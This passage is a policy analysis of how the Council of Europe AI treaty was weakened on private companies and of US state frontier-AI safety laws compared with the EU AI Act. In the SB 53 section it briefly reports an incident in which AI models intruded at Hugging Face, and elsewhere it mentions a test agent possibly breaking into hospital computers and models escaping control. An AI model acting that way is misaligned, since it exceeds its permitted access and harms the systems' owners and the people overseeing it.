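
### How the duty on companies became a choice

The committee's chair proposed the first text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). It applied the same rules to public bodies and private companies. It also banned social scoring, which means rating people's behaviour to decide their access to essential services, and barred public authorities from using biometric data to identify people or infer their emotions.

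The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 6 January, no longer contained the list of bans. It still covered companies but left each state to decide whether to ban anything. The dispute with the United States over companies became public months later, so it does not explain all of the weakening.

Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (June 2023) reported an American proposal to limit the treaty to public bodies and those acting for them. Governments could opt in to extend it to their companies. The EU preferred an opt-out, and the National Law Review describes an offer to let governments opt out of certain obligations temporarily.

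Both an opt-in and an opt-out let a government exempt its companies, but the defaults differ. Under an opt-in, a government has no obligations regarding its companies unless it chooses to accept them, whereas under an opt-out it is fully bound unless it publicly asks for an exemption. Euractiv noted that an opt-in would spare a government considerable embarrassment.

By December the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) contained three competing versions of its scope. One covered everyone, another covered public bodies and asked governments to take "appropriate steps" on companies, and the third covered everyone but let governments deal with companies "progressively". Talks stalled in late January 2024. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan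 and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies.

The March compromise sets no default rule for companies. Each party must declare whether it will apply the treaty's rules to them or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". Under the Council of Europe's commentary, these measures can be voluntary, so a government could ratify the treaty and rely on promises from its AI companies.

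| Subject | First draft, June 2022 | Final treaty, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Same rules as for public bodies | Each party chooses between the treaty's rules and other measures |
| National security | Covered, but governments could restrict some individual rights where necessary and proportionate | Parties need not apply the treaty |
| National defence | Excluded | Excluded |
| Banned uses | Social scoring and some biometric uses | None; each party assesses whether it needs a ban |
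| National supervision | Independent authorities with adequate staff, and procedures for imposing bans | Independent oversight, possibly from within an existing government body |
| Reports to the other parties | No regular reports | First report within two years, then periodically |
| Amendments | Every party must accept | Every party must accept |

The wording on national security also grew broader late in the talks. Most options in the December draft concerned "essential" national security interests, and one would have allowed exceptions only where necessary to protect them. The final text exempts any activity "related to" protecting national security, though it must still comply with international law. Ævarsdóttir's committee asked for a necessity test and the removal of the separate defence exemption, but governments accepted neither.

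International enforcement was weak from the start, since neither text lets an international body punish a state that breaks the rules. The final treaty is slightly stronger because it requires parties to report regularly, but the conference that receives their reports can only make recommendations.

### Signatures without ratifications

No single EU government could veto the EU's approval of the treaty. Like the AI Act, the treaty fell under the EU's powers over the internal market, so the Council could decide by qualified majority. The Parliament also had to consent. It did so in 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

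The EU joined as a single party. Once the EU has common rules on a subject, only it may conclude treaties that could affect those rules. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion* (2025) emphasises that the AI Act fully harmonises its field. Pre-emption therefore limits the treaties member states can make, as well as the laws they can pass.

By late October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* on Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's treaty database. No individual EU country is on the list. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so at least four more parties must ratify, including at least three members.

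According to the database, Norway will apply the treaty's rules to companies, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures. The remaining signatories can wait until they ratify to declare their choice.

### Whether a stricter treaty would have lost the United States

The treaty ended up close to what the reluctant governments wanted. The United States had wanted no duties concerning companies unless a government volunteered for them. It had to accept a general duty to address the risks and a requirement to declare publicly how it would do so, but a government can meet the general duty without passing a law.

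However, the other governments could have made a stricter treaty among themselves without American consent. Hoxtell reports that Germany, France, Spain and several other EU members considered wide participation more important than an ambitious text. A weaker treaty mattered less to them because the AI Act would give their citizens stronger protection whatever the treaty required. People in countries outside the EU, such as Switzerland or Ukraine, had more to lose, because the treaty might have filled a gap there. Their governments may still apply the treaty to companies or adopt stricter rules, but it no longer obliges them to.

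The American threat was probably credible. Congress had passed no general law on AI, and the Biden administration did not want to promise other countries more than it could deliver at home. The United States would also have lost little by refusing to sign, since it would have continued under its own law.

Campaigners argued in a letter to Secretary of State Antony Blinken that the United States should seek an exception for itself instead of asking every other country to give up safeguards. The compromise partly follows this approach by letting each party make its own choice. But governments that would have accepted binding duties get the same choice, and Ævarsdóttir's committee called the compromise a significant loophole.

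The concession won signatures from all five governments that had threatened to stay out, three of them on the first day. None had ratified the treaty two years later, so it does not yet bind any of them. A stricter text would probably have lost their signatures, but it is much less certain that it would have lost any ratifications.

### Tightening a weak treaty later

Supporters of the compromise argue that a treaty is easier to strengthen once many states belong to it. The drafters expected governments that exempt their companies to change their approach "over time". Ævarsdóttir's committee hoped that regular reports, peer pressure and the parties' generous reading of the text would encourage this. A government can change its declaration at any time without asking anyone else.

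Amending the treaty is much harder. Every party must accept an amendment before it takes effect, so each new party adds another veto. If the United States ratified, it could block a later amendment making the rules on companies compulsory for all parties. The other parties could still write a separate protocol, but it would bind only the states that joined it.

Experience with other treaties is mixed. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no limits on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but governments agreed on limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Unlike the AI treaty, the protocol also lets a large majority of its parties tighten existing limits for all of them. The Council of Europe's own record is less encouraging. It opened an update to its data protection treaty for signature in 2018, but five years later too few states had ratified the update for it to take effect.

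The Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty has a separate protocol on racist material online. The United States joined the treaty but not the protocol, which conflicted with its law on free speech. The protocol let other countries accept further obligations while keeping the United States in the main treaty, but it did not change American practice.

The AI treaty is not in force, so it provides no direct evidence yet. American policy at first moved away from regulation, when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. Peer pressure also depends on parties reporting to one another, and the treaty has only one party so far.

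### Why the AI Act leaves out military uses

The EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The AI Act's preamble states that international law is a better framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. The Act also rests on the EU's power to create an internal market, which is an awkward basis for regulating how armies fight.

These reasons only partly explain how broad the exclusion became. The Commission's 2021 proposal left out systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes and did not mention national security. In 2022 the governments added defence and national security to the exclusion, whether a public body or a company did the work. They also dropped the word "exclusively". The Parliament stayed close to the Commission's version. The final law keeps the governments' longer list but restores "exclusively".

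That word matters for products with more than one use. If a company sells an image-recognition program to both an army and a police force, the program must comply with the AI Act, although the army's use remains exempt. Without the word, the company could more easily have argued that the program's military purpose exempted it from the Act.

EU law arguably did not require such a broad exemption for companies. In 2020 the Court of Justice ruled that EU privacy law applied when governments ordered telecommunications companies to give data to their security services. The governments' wording for the AI Act prevents a similar result by exempting the activity regardless of who carries it out.

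Governments that disagreed about regulating companies all accepted an exemption for their own security services, so the exclusion was not the result of one reluctant government holding back the rest. No government had a veto over the AI Act, because it went through co-decision, and the ambassadors had approved the 2022 text unanimously.

### Where EU governments still have a veto

The EU could adopt a common position on military AI through its foreign and defence policy, but the voting rules are much stricter than for the AI Act.

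| Decision | Voting rule |
|---|---|
| A common position on military AI, for example for talks at the United Nations | Unanimity |
| A joint military operation | Unanimity |
| Common rules on arms exports | Unanimity |
| Export controls on civilian goods with military uses | Qualified majority, with the Parliament |
| EU funding for defence research | Qualified majority, with the Parliament |

Governments have some ways around a veto. A government can formally abstain, which lets the others go ahead without obliging it to apply the decision. The decision fails if the governments that abstain this way represent at least a third of the member states and at least a third of the EU's population. The heads of government can also agree unanimously to move some foreign-policy decisions to majority voting, but not decisions on military matters.

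Most of the methods that broke the deadlocks over cars and machinery are unavailable in foreign and defence policy. The Commission cannot force a decision by proposing a bill, because the EU treaties rule out legislation in this field. The Court of Justice has very little jurisdiction here, so it cannot issue a ruling that changes what happens when no agreement is reached.

Choosing a different legal basis is still one way to avoid deadlock. In 2021 the EU set up the European Defence Fund under its powers over industry and research, so the law needed only a qualified majority and the Parliament's approval. The law bars the fund from paying to develop weapons that could select and attack people without meaningful human control. Member states may develop such weapons with their own money.

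It is hard to say how much the veto has held back stricter rules. No government has had to block an EU law on military AI, because the Commission could not propose one. Many governments may not want common limits on their own armed forces, in which case majority voting would make little difference.

### What this leaves uncovered for frontier models

The AI Act's exclusion applies to AI systems and does not mention models. A company that puts a frontier model on the EU market therefore has the usual duties, even if an army is one of its customers. The army's own program built on that model is exempt. It is less clear whether the Act would cover a model trained only for a defence ministry. The Commission would have difficulty examining such a model anyway, because member states may withhold information they consider essential to their security.

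The Council of Europe's treaty does not fill this gap, because it also exempts national security and defence. It could in principle cover more civilian testing than the AI Act does, since it exempts research only if the system is not yet available for use and the tests could not interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test in which an agent might break into a hospital's computers would hardly qualify. But the EU's declaration uses the AI Act to apply the treaty to companies that market, supply or use AI systems in the EU. The treaty is therefore unlikely to add a duty for a company running a laboratory test that the Act does not cover.

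Governments have some good reasons to keep control of military AI. Inspectors from other countries could expose secret capabilities, and common limits would not bind Europe's adversaries. These reasons apply more to decisions about how to use a weapon than to basic safeguards on a powerful model. An intelligence service, like a company, can lose control of a model or have it stolen, and the damage could spread to countries that had no say in how the model was protected.

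## AI safety laws in the American states

Scharpf contrasted German federalism with that of the United States, where each level of government can legislate on its own. California can regulate an AI company without the consent of the federal government or Texas. The first state law on frontier AI came over a year after the EU's AI Act and is weaker in most respects, although the states should have passed rules sooner than the EU, or stronger ones, if the need for consent is what delays and weakens oversight. But other states soon copied the law and added to it.

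### California's vetoed bill and its successor

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill stricter than any a state has enacted since. The bill, titled the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers to have a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down completely before training one of the largest models. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that the attorney general could have held developers liable if a model they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) put the maximum penalty at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum would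 have been $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for each later one.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The Office of the Governor's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) argues that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* attributes the veto to fears for California's competitiveness in AI. No other government could block the bill, but California still had to consider where AI companies might move.

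Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended more transparency and incident reporting. The legislature followed with SB 53, which the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls a "weaker sequel". It dropped the vetoed bill's shutdown requirement, compulsory testing and liability provisions. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 also selects models by computing power, so the objection in his veto message applies to it. This suggests that the burden on companies mattered more to Newsom than he implied in the message.

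The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a plan for managing "catastrophic risk" from models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It counts only incidents in which the model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escapes control. Each developer decides how much risk is acceptable and can change its plan if it publishes its reasons within 30 days.

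SB 53 has gaps in its penalties and its reporting rules. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but only developers above the revenue threshold can be fined. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a very powerful model without risking a penalty under the law. Loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, so SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report its models' intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026. Bastians and Herbosch concluded that the EU's AI Act did require a report.

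### What New York and Illinois copied and added

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. It would have barred developers from releasing models they themselves judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its text with California's. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed on a compromise that mostly follows California's law but keeps several stricter provisions.

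*NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) records Governor Hochul's complaint that the original bill lacked "adequate specificity". *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* (Andrews) also mentions pressure from the technology industry. Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 and the final wording on 27 March 2026. The final wording dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut fines by 90%. Lawmakers had already removed independent audits and whistleblower protection before the bill reached her.

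New York still went further than California in some ways. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days, and allows larger fines for repeated violations. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator that can write further rules and is funded by the large developers. These companies must register with the office before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York. They supply details of their owners and contacts, but the office does not assess the model, so registration is not a safety licence.

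Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require an independent audit every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. In the version that the state senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors from having a financial interest in the company they audit and requires the company to publish a redacted copy of the audit report. The auditors check whether the company has followed the law and its own safety plan, but they need not decide whether the plan is good enough.

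| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | September 2025 | December 2025, revised March 2026 | July 2026 | May 2024 |
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety plans and audits 2028 | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations, or by designation |
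| Main duty of large developers | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Test the model and reduce its risks |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Independent check | Company states how it uses outside experts | Company states how it uses outside experts | Yearly audit of compliance | Commission can test the model; code normally requires outside testing |
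| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Order to withdraw an unsafe model | No such power | No such power | No such power | Yes |

All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Their laws also share most definitions, often word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the laws have created a national standard in practice, because developers release their models across the country. Levi and colleagues call the same laws part of an "emerging patchwork".

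New York weakened its bill to match California's law, while Illinois started from California's law and made it stricter. Copying another state's law therefore does not always produce the stronger rule. But the states did not compete for companies by passing ever weaker laws, since each new law was at least as strict as California's on reporting and fines.

### How the states compare with the EU

The EU adopted the AI Act 16 months before Newsom signed SB 53, and its duties for frontier models took effect five months before California's. California was quicker only on enforcement, since it could fine companies from January 2026, seven months before the European Commission could.

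The EU's rules are also stronger on most points. The EU could fine a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion up to $600 million, while the maximum fine for a first violation in any of the three states is $1 million. The state laws rely on what companies publish and report, whereas the Commission can investigate for itself.

The state laws have clearer rules than the EU's AI Act on models that a company has not released. They apply once a developer starts training a frontier model, and they require large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Lawyers still dispute whether the AI Act covers unreleased models.

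The states' separate powers have so far helped more with adding to rules than with adopting the first ones. Illinois required audits nine months after California's SB 53 became law, without needing California's agreement. In the EU, a minority of governments could probably have blocked such a change. But Illinois could not make California change its law, and it affected California's companies only because they also do business in Illinois.

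The comparison cannot isolate the effect of joint decisions, because much else differs. Many leading AI companies are based in California, so the state was regulating its own employers and taxpayers. The AI Act's rules on AI models fall mainly on foreign companies, which makes it easier for European governments to be strict. A governor can also veto a state bill, while no single person can veto an EU law.

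The three state laws are also not independent tests, because New York and Illinois copied much of theirs. All three states had Democratic governors, and most other states have no comparable law. The EU's earlier decision may also have affected these laws, because state lawmakers could ask less of companies that already had to test their models for the European market.

### The attempt to stop the states without a federal rule

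Congress can override state laws by passing a federal one. In 2025 Republicans tried to bar states for ten years from regulating AI. They put the ban in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Opponents can usually hold up other bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to proceed. A compromise would have shortened the ban to five years. In July the Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

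The ban would have created the danger that Scharpf described, in which the lower governments lose their power before the higher one can agree on a rule. States could not have enforced laws like SB 53, and the bill put no federal safety duties in their place. Companies that preferred no regulation would have needed only to block agreement in Congress. As long as the states keep their powers, their laws stay in force even if Congress deadlocks.

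President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered onerous. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois passed its law the following year.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, for example by burdening trade between states too heavily. New York may have reduced the risk of such a ruling by limiting its law to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every federal move against state AI laws since December 2025 and argues that neither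 a president nor an agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### The bills of 2026

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that offered federal safety rules in return for limits on the states. Their Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. Large developers would have had to publish safety plans, report incidents and hire licensed auditors every six months. Unlike auditors in Illinois, they would also have judged whether a company's precautions were adequate. Companies would have had to report a lapse of control even if it injured no one.

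Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that opponents thought the draft took too much power from the states, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the draft to affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most, and pointed out that a model's development is hard to separate from its use. For example, a state law on chatbots may require a company to change how it trains the model behind them.

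The three-year limit would have given states some protection against a federal rule that proved too weak. Their powers would have returned automatically unless Congress voted to extend the ban, so deadlock would eventually have favoured them.

Obernolte and Trahan revised the draft and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would override state laws only on the catastrophic risks that the federal rules address, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. States could still legislate on child safety, privacy and consumer protection. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft but endorsed this version. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers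 no way to report violations.

Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

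The 2025 ban offered the states no federal safety rules, while the Obernolte–Trahan bills offered quite demanding ones. State laws probably contributed to this change, because companies that want a single national standard now need votes from lawmakers who support state safeguards. Rapid advances in AI and the incidents of July 2026 may have mattered as much.

### The case for a national rule

Supporters of override argue that AI companies sell the same product nationwide. States considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and enacted over 100, by MultiState's count. A company may have to follow several sets of definitions and report the same incident to several offices. Obernolte and Trahan say in their summary of the FRONTIER Act that it would set uniform national standards to avoid such a patchwork, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national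 rules for advanced AI* (2026).

For frontier models, the burden is still modest because the three laws are similar. A company that reports within 72 hours also meets California's deadline. The problem would be more serious if one state required something that another prohibited, or if many states demanded separate audits. Leaving the matter to the states also raises a democratic objection, because California's rules can shape a product sold everywhere, and people in Ohio cannot vote California's lawmakers out.

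National security is a stronger reason for federal control. Judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may require secret intelligence and specialists that few states have. In June 2026 the White House set up a voluntary programme for companies to share certain models with the federal government before release, to be assessed for security risks. A federal law could make this compulsory, and the federal government would not have to compete with fifty states for the same experts.

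These arguments support a federal rule, but do not require states to lose their powers before one exists. SB 53 avoids a gap in regulation by allowing California to let companies follow a federal rule on reporting incidents instead of its own, provided the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. If the federal rule is later weakened and no longer meets that standard, California must withdraw the permission. The Illinois bill extended this approach to the whole law, on condition that the federal rules also require comparable audits.

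California and Illinois themselves override local governments. California's SB 53 cancels city and county rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers, and the Illinois bill reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. But each state included its own rule in the same law, so there was no period when neither level of government could act.

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think that a federal standard is possible but that the patchwork of state laws will continue. Trump can still veto a bill, so the two parties will probably have to agree on any federal law. If they don't, the New York and Illinois laws will still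 take effect on 1 January 2027.
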